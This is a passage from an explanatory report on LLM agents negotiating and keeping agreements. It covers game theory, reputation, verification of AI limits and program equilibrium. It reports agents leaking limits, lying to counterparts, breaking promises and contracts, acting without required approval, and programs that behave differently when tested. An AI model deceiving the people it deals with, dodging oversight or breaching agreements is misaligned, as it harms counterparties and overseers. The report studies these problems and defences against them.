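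Leaks were much more common, with agents telling the other side their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. To measure the resulting loss, Liu edited the first messages of two small models to include the limit. In negotiations that reached a deal without a leak when the message was unedited, the principal lost about 30% of the available surplus after the edit. The other side's program always exploited the disclosure by offering exactly the limit and refusing to move. Current LLMs often fail to exploit such information, so the loss against them would probably be smaller.

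An automatic profit check is the simplest defence against accepting a bad offer. In *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer in 13 of 270 negotiations, and the researchers' software blocked all 13. In 11 of them, the model's written explanation recommended rejecting the offer. In one case, a buyer that valued a good at 41.4 tried to accept a price of 55. The check prevented the loss, but the two sides never reached a deal, even though the seller's cost was 35 and any price between that and 41.4 would have profited both.

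Limits enforced outside the model can cover more than profit. *Market Signal Injection* describes software that keeps a pricing agent's price above cost, within a fixed range and within 15% of its previous price, whatever the model proposes. Liu tested a similar check on binding actions with Qwen3.5-9B. It cut agreements beyond the principal's limit from 4% of negotiations to zero, and actions without required approval from 12% to 2%. The deal rate fell from 59% to 54%. The check had no effect on leaks because it did not read the agent's messages. A numerical leak test like the one MACH Alliance's developers use would address that part of the problem.

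These checks also depend on accurate figures. If a buyer plans to resell the goods, a bad demand forecast could lead the software to approve a losing contract or block a profitable one.

Human reviewers can catch mistakes that are hard to express as a rule. But an agent may not ask for approval when it should, so software needs to enforce the threshold for asking. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, and describes a feature in Anthropic's coding agent that lets them approve a whole plan in advance. In a negotiation, a person could similarly approve a range of terms and review only the exceptions. Even an attentive reviewer can't undo a leak if the other side has seen the agent's negotiating limit before the final offer arrives for review.

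### Whether honesty pays

An agent can be honest without revealing everything. It can keep private the worst terms it would accept, and so avoid much of the disadvantage of disclosing them. It is harder to determine whether lying would get the principal a better deal than silence.

The evidence on whether lying pays in single deals is mixed. The informed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments made misleading claims and still did worse than their opponents. All five models earned about half of the surplus on average despite differences in honesty, but this is weak evidence because a model that bargains with its own copy will average about half whenever it reaches a deal. Training for profit reduced honesty, but the trained sellers kept most of their price advantage in completed deals even without messages, so their gains seem to have come mainly from extreme demands. Some trained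 buyers did rely on their messages.

A lie can also make a good deal harder to reach. In the negotiation from *Who Should Know What?* in which both sides missed a small gain, the seller, whose cost was 22.4, told the buyer that 25 was below its cost, although its private explanation recognised that 25 was profitable. It later rejected 26 for the same false reason. The lie may not have caused the failure, but a seller that has called 25 a loss can't easily accept 26 without exposing the lie.

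Future business makes honesty more valuable. Suppose a seller expects to make ten more sales to the same buyer, gaining 20 on each, and a lie would add 10 to today's gain. If the buyer would leave on discovering the lie, the seller risks 200 to gain 10, so lying is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. That chance depends on what the lie is about. A buyer may never learn the seller's true cost, but it will notice if the goods are defective or arrive late. False claims about such facts can also create legal liability, as Air Canada found with its chatbot.

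A firm with regular customers could sensibly let its agent keep price limits private but forbid it to make false claims about the product or its delivery. Meta took a broader approach with Cicero, its 2022 system for playing the board game Diplomacy, designing it to be largely honest with players whose cooperation it would need again. There is less direct evidence for commercial agents. The MIT competition and Microsoft's benchmark both treated each negotiation as separate, so no opponent could refuse to deal again with an agent that had cheated it.

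## Keeping agreements through repetition, reputation and monitoring

When a deal is too small to sue over, or no court has power over both sides, whether the parties keep it depends on what each can do to the other later and whether each can tell what the other is doing.

### Why a signed deal can fail

Suppose a supplier agrees to ship good parts every month and a customer agrees to pay for them in full. The supplier can break the agreement by cutting quality, and the customer by withholding part of the payment. Each has to choose before it sees what the other has done. Their monthly gains are:

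| Gains to customer and supplier | Supplier keeps the deal | Supplier breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer keeps the deal | 3 and 3 | 0 and 5 |
| Customer breaks it | 5 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

If the supplier keeps the deal, the customer gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If the supplier breaks it, the customer gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Breaking the deal is better for the customer in both cases, and the same is true for the supplier. So both break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and signing a contract doesn't change it unless there is some penalty for a breach.

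Recent AI models play a single round much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games with this kind of conflict and told each to maximise its own points. The newer models nearly always took the selfish action. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

### How much the future has to matter

The calculation changes if the two firms expect to trade every month with no fixed end. Suppose each keeps the deal until the other breaks it, then breaks it in every later month, a strategy called a grim trigger. Let δ again measure patience, but now also account for the chance that the relationship ends. A customer who discounts next month's gains by 2% and sees a 10% chance that the supplier will close by then has a δ of about 0.88.

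Keeping the deal is worth 3 every month, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it is worth 5 in the first month and 1 in each later month, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A party that breaks the deal gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later month. When δ is 0.5, all the later months together are worth as much as one month today, so the gain and the loss cancel out. A larger temptation requires more patience. If breaking the deal brought 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.75.

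Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to break the deal every month, breaking it remains the best response at any δ. A known final month also undermines the deal, because neither firm can later punish a breach made in that month. Both firms will therefore break the deal in the last month whatever happened earlier, which removes the reason to keep it in the month before, and so on back to the first month.

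In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation in single rounds and 59% when each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. In a simulation where users gradually switched to the models that earned most, the figure rose to 99%.

The models' behaviour barely changed when the chance of another round was 70% or 90%. This may not reflect a failure to think about the future. The comparison used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the threshold for sustaining cooperation is also 50%, so cooperation was sustainable at all three probabilities tested. A test with a 30% chance of another round would be more informative.

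### Missed breaches and false alarms

So far, each firm has seen every breach. Now suppose a breach comes to light with probability p, and one that escapes notice this month never comes out. A single breach still gains 2 today, but the later losses now occur only with probability p. The expected loss is 2pδ/(1 − δ), so the deal holds if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + p).

When inspections catch every breach, δ must be at least 0.5, the same threshold as before. When they catch one in four, δ must be at least 0.8. Very patient parties can rely on weak inspections. With a δ of 0.9, for example, they need to catch only one breach in nine. If δ is below 0.5, even perfect inspections can't sustain the agreement.

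An honest party can also be wrongly accused when a lorry breaks down or a sensor fails, and under a grim trigger that one mistake ends cooperation for good. If an alarm sounds with probability p when someone breaks the deal and with probability q when no one does, the threshold for δ becomes 1/(1 + p − 2q). With p at 0.25, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required δ from 0.8 to 0.87. The threshold rises because honest behaviour protects the relationship less well, and because a relationship that will probably end by accident is worth less to begin with.

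When monitoring produces false alarms, more forgiving strategies can do better than permanent punishment. Suppose two firms have a discount factor δ of 0.9, and inspections catch every breach but raise a false alarm in one month out of ten. If punishment is permanent, cooperation lasts ten months on average, and each firm's discounted average gain falls from 3 a month to about 2.05. If the firms return to the deal after two months of punishment, the average is about 2.71 and a breach is still unprofitable. One month of punishment would be too short to deter a breach.

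Forgiveness works in this example because the inspections catch every breach. If they miss most breaches, the few punishments have to be harsh enough to make up for the breaches that go unpunished.

### When talk helps

A firm wrongly suspected of breaking an agreement will want to explain itself, but a firm that did break it will offer the same explanation. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) builds this problem into an experiment by randomly reversing one in ten of the actions its agents intend. Agents can send messages to repair their reputations after such an accident, and those instructed to deceive can pretend that a deliberate action was an accident.

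Cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, is informative only if the sender would have said something else had the facts been different. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between a customer and a supplier, the customer wants the supplier to ship good parts whether or not it plans to pay. It will promise to pay either way, so the supplier learns nothing from the promise.

Talk is more useful when interests align. Suppose two firms need to use the same data format and don't much care which. If one announces that it will use format A and expects the other to believe it, the announcing firm has no reason to use anything else. In a long relationship, talk can also settle what counts as a breach, which reduces false alarms.

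*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) tested whether messages make agents more consistent. The study used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2). About 19,200 pairs of agents each played ten rounds of one of four games, which arranged payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 to create more or less conflict. In half of the pairs, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

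This measures only whether an agent repeats its actions, so an agent that broke every promise by taking the same selfish action ten times would count as perfectly stable. Cooperation and average payoffs also rose, so the messages had some benefit beyond consistency.

Much of the drop reflects unusual behavior by two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they changed their action more than 90% of the time, even in a game where one action was always better. Choosing at random would produce at most 50%. Switching fell by only 14.5 percentage points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. In a follow-up test on Qwen, irrelevant text reduced expected switching by 7.4 points, compared with 12.9 for the partner's real message, so part of the effect does not depend on what the partner said.

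Lorè and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to larger or reasoning models. There is little reason to expect it to, because a frontier model that already plays consistently has no such alternation to correct. For frontier models, it matters more whether their actions match their promises.

### Whether stronger agents keep their promises

The best evidence comes from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash as customers and suppliers in a simulated catering contract. The agents reached agreement in 98.1% of negotiations. In a separate experiment, they carried out 180 contracts that the researchers had written, with a simulated partner that kept its side as long as they did. No court could intervene, and the parties could not talk or renegotiate after signing.

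The share of games in which the agents broke these contracts without provocation ranged from 16% for Gemini as a supplier to 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer. GPT-5.6 Sol typically made its payments until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last one. This is the final-month problem in its simplest form, since the supplier had nothing left to withhold. Breaking the contract this way raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 6% compared with a program that honoured it.

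The agents breached contracts that were easy to fulfil about as often as harder ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. But the agents were instructed to maximise their own gains, and the game had no penalty for a breach after the last delivery. The results are therefore better evidence about contracts without enforcement than about a defect in the models.

Sajja and Zimmermann greatly reduced the breach rate without changing the game. It fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when they told agents not to break the contract or warned them that a breach could lose them future deals. The agents earned less as a result, particularly as suppliers, so a principal that cares only about the current contract has a reason to leave such a sentence out. The other side can't see whether the agent's instructions include it.

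A more capable model doesn't necessarily keep its promises more often. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models a public promise in a one-round game and let them choose a different action in private. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of cases. The small Qwen3-30B did so 29% of the time and the much larger Qwen3-235B 57%. GPT-5 did so 64% of the time, more often than one of its two smaller versions and less often than the other. The models had not made these promises themselves, and many of the breaches hurt no one.

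A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had groups of five agents make their own announcements over ten rounds. In one game, the agents split a restaurant bill equally. Everyone does better if all order the cheap dish, but each gains by ordering the expensive one. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 97% of the time in this game, but only 15% in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in the second game. Announcements were more reliable when agents had less to gain from lying, as the theory of cheap talk suggests.

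Mixing models created a different problem. When one Llama 4 Maverick agent played with four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 a round and they earned 2.62. It seemed to treat their announcements as commitments, while they did not consider them binding. GPT-5.2 and Claude agents did not exploit each other in this way. By the fourth round they were not cooperating, but they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish.

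### Reputation when an agent can change its name

Most firms deal with many partners, and reputation lets future partners punish a firm for breaching an earlier agreement with someone else. The formula for missed breaches still applies if p is the chance that those partners hear of the breach and believe the report.

LLM agents have so far made poor use of reputation. When Tewolde and colleagues changed the partners every round but showed each agent its new partner's recent actions, the models achieved 32% of the possible gain, compared with 59% when partners stayed the same. When the agents could also see the histories of their partner's past partners, the figure fell to 23%. In theory, the extra history should help, because it lets agents distinguish a partner that cheated from one that was punishing a cheat. The models may struggle with long records.

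Reputation also needs an identity that is hard to abandon, and software can change names much more easily than a person can. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, point out that principals can start and end agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation requires. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) makes the same argument about markets, where an agent can take the money it holds for others and return under a new name.

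One defence is to distrust newcomers. In the monthly supply deal, suppose a firm with a δ of 0.8 breaks its contract, gains 2 and starts again under a new name. If new partners treat it badly for one month, it loses only 1.6. If they do so for two months, it loses 2.88, which is more than it gained. But every honest newcomer has to go through the same two months. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this an inherent social cost of cheap pseudonyms.

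Agents can also inflate their own reputations by reviewing themselves under other identities. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, lets agents leave feedback on each other. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities were placeholders and that manipulation through multiple identities was widespread on all three blockchains it examined. *AgentValve* (2026) measured the typical cost of a false review at about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain. Removing suspect reviewers left between 16% and 87% of rated agents with no feedback, depending on the blockchain.

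*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified principal, so that a hundred endorsements from one company's agents count as one. Credentials like those in the MACH Alliance's prototype could establish that tie. An agent's record would then belong to the firm, which can't disappear as easily as its software.

An accurate record may still not predict what an agent does next. A developer can update the model, or the principal can replace it and keep the name. Even adding or removing one sentence in the prompt made a large difference to how often Sajja and Zimmermann's agents broke their contracts. One advantage of copying is that a thousand copies of an agent with identical instructions would build up a record much faster than one employee could. But that record should lapse, or at least count for less, when the model or its instructions change.

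An agent can also build a good record in a hundred small deals so that it is trusted with a large one, and then cheat. A sensible buyer would therefore limit how much it entrusts to any agent at once, however good its record. *AgentValve* takes this approach to payments.

### Checking a supply contract

Sajja and Zimmermann's catering contract shows how much monitoring depends on what each side can see. Both parties see the payments and the meals. Only the caterer sees its stock, the current price of ingredients, how much food has spoiled and how much its suppliers failed to deliver. The customer can count the meals itself and will notice every shortfall, but it can't tell whether the caterer cheated or had trouble with prices, spoilage or suppliers.

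The customer could ask to see the caterer's books, but these would also reveal costs that the caterer has good reason to hide from someone it will bargain with again. It is simpler to define compliance by things both sides can count. For example, the contract can reduce the next payment after a shortfall or carry the missing meals over to the following week. The customer then doesn't need to know why the meals are missing, and a delivery problem need not end the relationship.

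The agents included such clauses only when the researchers prompted them to, and the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. Such clauses also leave the last payment unprotected. Moving it before the last delivery would only give the caterer, instead of the customer, a reason to default. To protect the final exchange, the parties need future business, a deposit held by a third party, or a court.

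### Checking limits on AI development

Governments face the same problem and have more to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether countries' declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what the country declared is really there, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Completeness is much harder to establish because inspectors have to look for sites no one has told them about. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but as of 2021 none had taken place.

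Agreements on AI would need both kinds of check. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants AI labs to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. Each lab might prefer that all comply, but it could gain a lead by secretly exceeding the limits while its rivals complied.

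*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three tasks for inspectors: finding the computers, confirming that known computers aren't running a large training job, and confirming that a model's test results are genuine.

Some monitoring is possible from a distance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Finding undeclared computers is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) claims, based on a single analysis, that inspectors could detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The size of the smallest detectable facility is unknown, and researchers have done little work on detecting sites whose operators actively hide them.

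An inspector could measure a declared chip's electricity use to learn what the chip is doing without reading its owner's code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) records the current that an Nvidia H200 draws, including during training runs disguised as ordinary use of a finished model. Alternatively, the chip could sign a statement about the work it did, which could show compliance without revealing the model or its data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this still needs research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips. Both sides would also have to trust the signing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid that requirement by recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips.

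These methods raise p, the chance of catching a breach, but they don't supply the punishment. *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection and leaves open what response would deter a violation. In the repeated game, the injured party can still retaliate next month. But if a secret training run gave one side a lasting advantage, its rival might be certain of the breach and still have no effective way to respond.

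## Committing through programs that can read each other

A firm that lets a program decide whether to keep a deal may be able to show its partner the code, so that the partner's program can respond to what that code will do. A person can't show the other side the thought process that will later decide whether they keep a promise. In theory, sharing code lets two parties keep a deal even if they will never trade again and no court can enforce it.

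### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In a single month of the earlier supply deal, each side gets 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if both break it. If only one side breaks it, that side gets 5 and the other gets 0, so both break it. Now suppose each side submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's code before it acts.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave this idea its name. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, one for each party, where neither party gains by switching to a different program. In Tennenholtz's example, both parties submit the same program, which keeps the deal if the other program is identical to it and otherwise breaks the deal. This is possible because a computer can compare programs as files as well as run them.

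The two files match, so each party gets 3. If the customer switches to any other program, the files no longer match, so the supplier's program breaks the deal and the customer gets at most 1. The same applies to the supplier. With an ordinary promise, the customer could quietly change its mind after the supplier had relied on the promise. Here, the customer can't change its conduct without changing its program, and the supplier's program responds to that change before any goods have moved.

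This arrangement works only if the programs match character for character. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview (Filan, 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*) that an extra space would ruin it, as would writing the same rule in the opposite order, with "if the programs differ, break the deal" first. Two firms with identical intentions would then get 1 each. They could avoid this by agreeing on the text in advance, but that becomes harder when the programs do more than make this one decision.

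### Proving that the other side will cooperate

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, the customer's program runs the supplier's, which runs the customer's again, and neither reaches a decision.

One solution is for the program to search instead for a mathematical proof that the other program will keep the deal with it. If it finds a proof, it keeps the deal. Otherwise, it breaks the deal. As long as the rules of proof never prove anything false, no one can exploit this program, because it keeps the deal only with a partner that will do the same.

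It is less obvious what happens when two copies meet. Each seems to need the other to find a proof first, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact both succeed, because of a 1955 result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a system of proof can establish that if a statement P has a proof, then P is true. The theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, since such systems can't prove in general that their own proofs are reliable. Here the code supplies what is missing:

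1. Let P be the statement that this program keeps the deal with its copy.
2. If P had a proof, the program would find it, because that is what it searches for. It would then keep the deal, so P would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the code alone, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Both programs find this proof and keep the deal.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the result still holds if the program checks only proofs up to some length, such as a million characters.

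These steps also work when P describes a bad outcome. A more lenient program keeps the deal unless it finds a proof that the other side will break it. When two copies of this program meet, the same reasoning leads both to break the deal, which is the worst joint result.

If the lenient program meets the strict one, the lenient program keeps the deal and the strict one breaks it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved this open problem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They noticed that swapping "keep" and "break" throughout one program turns it into the other. The same swap turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. Since no one can exploit the strict program, it must be the one that breaks the deal.

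### Simulating the other side

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, makes the simpler idea of copying the other program workable. With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's program keeps the deal without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its choice.

Suppose both parties submit this program with ε set to 10%. The customer's program will probably run the supplier's, which will probably run the customer's, and so on, but each run has a 10% chance of being the last. The chain lasts ten runs on average and has about a 0.5% chance of exceeding 50. The last program keeps the deal, and each earlier one copies the choice of the program it ran, so both parties keep the deal.

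A customer that always breaks the deal would get cooperation from the supplier's program only 10% of the time and average 1.4, compared with 3 for keeping the deal. Breaking it half the time would bring about 2.4. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable as long as ε is no more than a third. Above that, the supplier's program leaves so many breaches unpunished that the customer gains by breaking the deal occasionally.

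Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. For the program, the earlier rounds take place inside the simulation.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this approach also works with programs that are too opaque to prove anything about. But with three parties, each program has two others to simulate, and with ε at 10% every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the process may never finish. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. Each simulated program receives a later part of the sequence and so starts closer to the point where the simulations stop.

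Two firms that write their programs separately may not choose the same method. Oesterheld (2022) proves that the proof-searching program and the simulating one still keep the deal with each other. The exact-copy program breaks it with both. But a more cautious proof-based program also checks that its partner would punish someone who always breaks the deal. If it requires punishment at least 95% of the time, it will break the deal with a simulating program whose ε is 10%, because that program punishes only 90% of the time.

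### Whether AI models can read each other's code

Early attempts to apply these ideas went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the top three ignored that code and played at random. LLMs might do better, because they can often work out what a program does without a formal proof.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84% of the time, so its predictions must have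 been based on the code's logic. Models were less accurate on programs that act partly at random.

An accuracy of 88% might be enough to support cooperation. Suppose the supplier's program misreads the customer's 12% of the time, whether or not the customer intends to keep the deal. The customer would average 2.64 by keeping the deal and 1.48 by breaking it, and keeping it would remain the better choice until the error rate reached about 29%. But this assumes errors are accidental. A dishonest customer would search for code that the supplier's model misreads, whereas the programs in this test came from a public library and were not written to fool an LLM.

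Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2, an open model, write programs to play against each other. After each of ten encounters, the agents saw the other side's code and could rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception (the cooperative type), and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

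It is hard to say how much reading the code contributed. The programs inspected each other mostly in the first encounter and later relied more on past results. Each encounter also lasted ten rounds, and repetition can support cooperation without any shared code.

Glass had players write their strategies in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player either split a sum evenly with another or kept it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies to decide what the first player's strategy required. Of the nine strategies, the seven that took the other player's text into account ranked highest, followed by the one that always shared and then the one that never shared.

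The scoring made cooperation attractive, because players gained about five times as much from receiving half the money as they lost from giving it up. Claude also applied every strategy as written, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another.

### How much the parties need to see

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other's code. They used eight simple programs for playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, including the strict and lenient proof-searchers and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each program received the probability that it was facing each of the eight. It cooperated if there was a high enough chance that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it could read all of the opponent's code.

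Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence and a signal based on behaviour removed 47% of their uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every population the researchers simulated reached it. When programs required only 50% confidence, cooperation was possible once a signal based on behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty, or one based on similarities in the code removed 7%. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

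These thresholds would change with a different set of programs. The computer-checked proofs establish how the programs act towards each other, but the findings about populations come from simulations. The outcomes of two pairings also depend on an unsolved problem in logic. Under full transparency, all the simulated populations reached full cooperation when one answer was assumed, and 95.9% did when the other was. The researchers leave open whether more transparency always helps.

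### Bad equilibria, races and threats

Programs that can read each other make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. But if both parties submit programs that always break the deal, neither gains by being the only one to switch.

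In the supply deal, that minimum is 1. Suppose the supplier's program always keeps the deal and the customer's keeps it only a third of the time, and each program breaks the deal if the other departs from this arrangement. The customer averages 4.33 and the supplier 1. The supplier can't do better by switching programs, because it would then get at most 1. The parties therefore still have to bargain over which programs to use.

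The order in which the two sides publish their programs can decide who gets the better deal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, publishing first can help both sides. If the customer publishes a program that runs the supplier's program and copies its move, the supplier's best reply is a program that keeps the deal. But in the earlier sale, where the seller's cost is 60 and the good is worth 100 to the buyer, the buyer can fix the price at 61 if it publishes first, and the seller can fix it at 99 if it does.

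This can lead to a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does and ignores anything the other commits to later. The winner may have to commit before it knows enough about the other side. A buyer that fixes its price at 61 and then meets a seller with a cost of 65 loses a sale worth 35. If the buyer commits to 61 and the seller commits to 99 at the same moment, they also lose the sale. This is the same deadlock that occurs between strict mandates, except that no person can step in if the programs are binding.

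Readable programs can also make threats more believable. People often doubt a threat if carrying it out would hurt whoever made it, but they can read in a program that it will carry out the threat anyway. One defence is to use a program that others can see never gives in. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld compares a government's policy of not negotiating with terrorists to a line in its source code. Such a policy deters only someone who learns of it before committing to the threat. If both sides commit without seeing each other's programs, the threat may be carried out even though no one gains from it.

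### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a conflict that leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how the conflict would otherwise have ended. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. It is useful when the parties can make binding agreements but can't agree on what would happen without one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example that could describe two firms fighting over a market. Each firm can press its claim or yield:

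| Gains to firm 1 and firm 2 | Original dispute | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both press | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| Only firm 1 presses | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Only firm 2 presses | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both yield | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

The firms could agree to both yield and get 3 each. But if each expects the other to yield, each expects to get 5 and will reject that agreement. A firm might also pretend to expect this in order to get better terms.

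In the replacement, the firms agree beforehand on what to do in each case, then each writes "press" or "yield" on a piece of paper and they reveal their choices together. The extra value comes from having firm 2 withdraw completely, which it would never choose by itself, and which leaves firm 1 with 8. Firm 1 then pays firm 2 part of the 8. It pays 3 if only firm 1 wrote "press", 5 if only firm 2 did, and 4 if neither did. If both wrote "press", they draw lots, with a 7 in 12 chance that both yield and a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash.

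The replacement dispute keeps some risk of a clash so that the firms' incentives stay the same. In the original dispute, pressing gains a firm 2 if the other yields and loses it 10 if the other presses. In the replacement, both figures are halved, to 1 and 5, so a firm that would have pressed before has just as much reason to press now. Whatever the two firms would have done, neither ends up worse off and at least one does better.

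The argument assumes that the firms would make the same choices in both versions, but people or LLMs might not. There may also be several improvements that favour different sides, and the parties would have to choose between them.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, principals sent representatives with altered goals, so each side needed to know the actual goals of the other's representative. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, instead use promises that others can check by watching what the parties do and that a court or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce. Programs could also make the improvement themselves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that work out how their default versions would have acted and, if the result is wasteful, replace it with one better for both parties.

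### Whether the program on display is the one that decides

The main objection to this approach is that AI agents are not short programs that anyone can read. An LLM's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* why one neural network can't usefully take another's weights as input. There are too many of them, and rearranging a network's internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. Running the network avoids these problems but shows only how it behaves in the cases tested.

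A firm could also show its partner one program and use another. Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each party can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. They prove that the stable outcomes, leaving aside random choices between programs, are then exactly those of the ordinary game without shared code. In the one-time supply deal, this means both parties break the agreement. Testing a program in advance doesn't help if it can distinguish the test from the real transaction.

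One reply is that only a small part of the agent needs to be readable. An LLM could handle the conversation while a short program controls the money and pays the supplier when a delivery arrives. The supplier then has to understand only that program. Lin and colleagues propose a similar design, in which an LLM writes its strategy as ordinary code for other agents to read. They tested it only on cooperative games, where agents had no reason to hide anything.

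A short program of this kind can bind a firm only in matters that the program controls. If a customer can ask its bank to reverse a payment, the published code offers the seller little protection. The published code should leave out private price limits.

Hardware could help with substitution. Some chips can sign a statement identifying the software they have loaded, so a partner that trusts the chip's manufacturer can check that the software matches the published code. The statement doesn't explain how a neural network will behave, so this works best with a short program. It also can't guarantee that the owner will act on the program's decision. For example, a supplier's program can decide to send good parts while its warehouse ships bad ones. Tennenholtz has both programs run on one shared computer, but notes that the computer doesn't have to carry out their choices itself.

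Knowing that the other side uses the same model is weak evidence about what its agent will do. Each party might expect the other's agent to reason as its own does, without reading the model's weights, but agents for different principals have different instructions. In the catering experiment, adding a single sentence to the instructions changed how often agents broke their contracts.

Agents that can make enforceable contracts don't need to read each other's programs. In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let learning agents agree to binding payments that depend on their actions. They proved that if the agents can observe everything relevant and have a wide enough choice of contracts, their equilibrium behaviour maximises the group's total gain.

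In the supply deal, the parties could agree that anyone who breaks the agreement pays the other 3. If the supplier keeps the deal, a customer that breaks it would then get 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 it would get by keeping it. If the supplier breaks the deal, the customer would get 3 in compensation by keeping it, but only 1 by breaking it too. The customer therefore does better by keeping the deal, whatever the supplier does.

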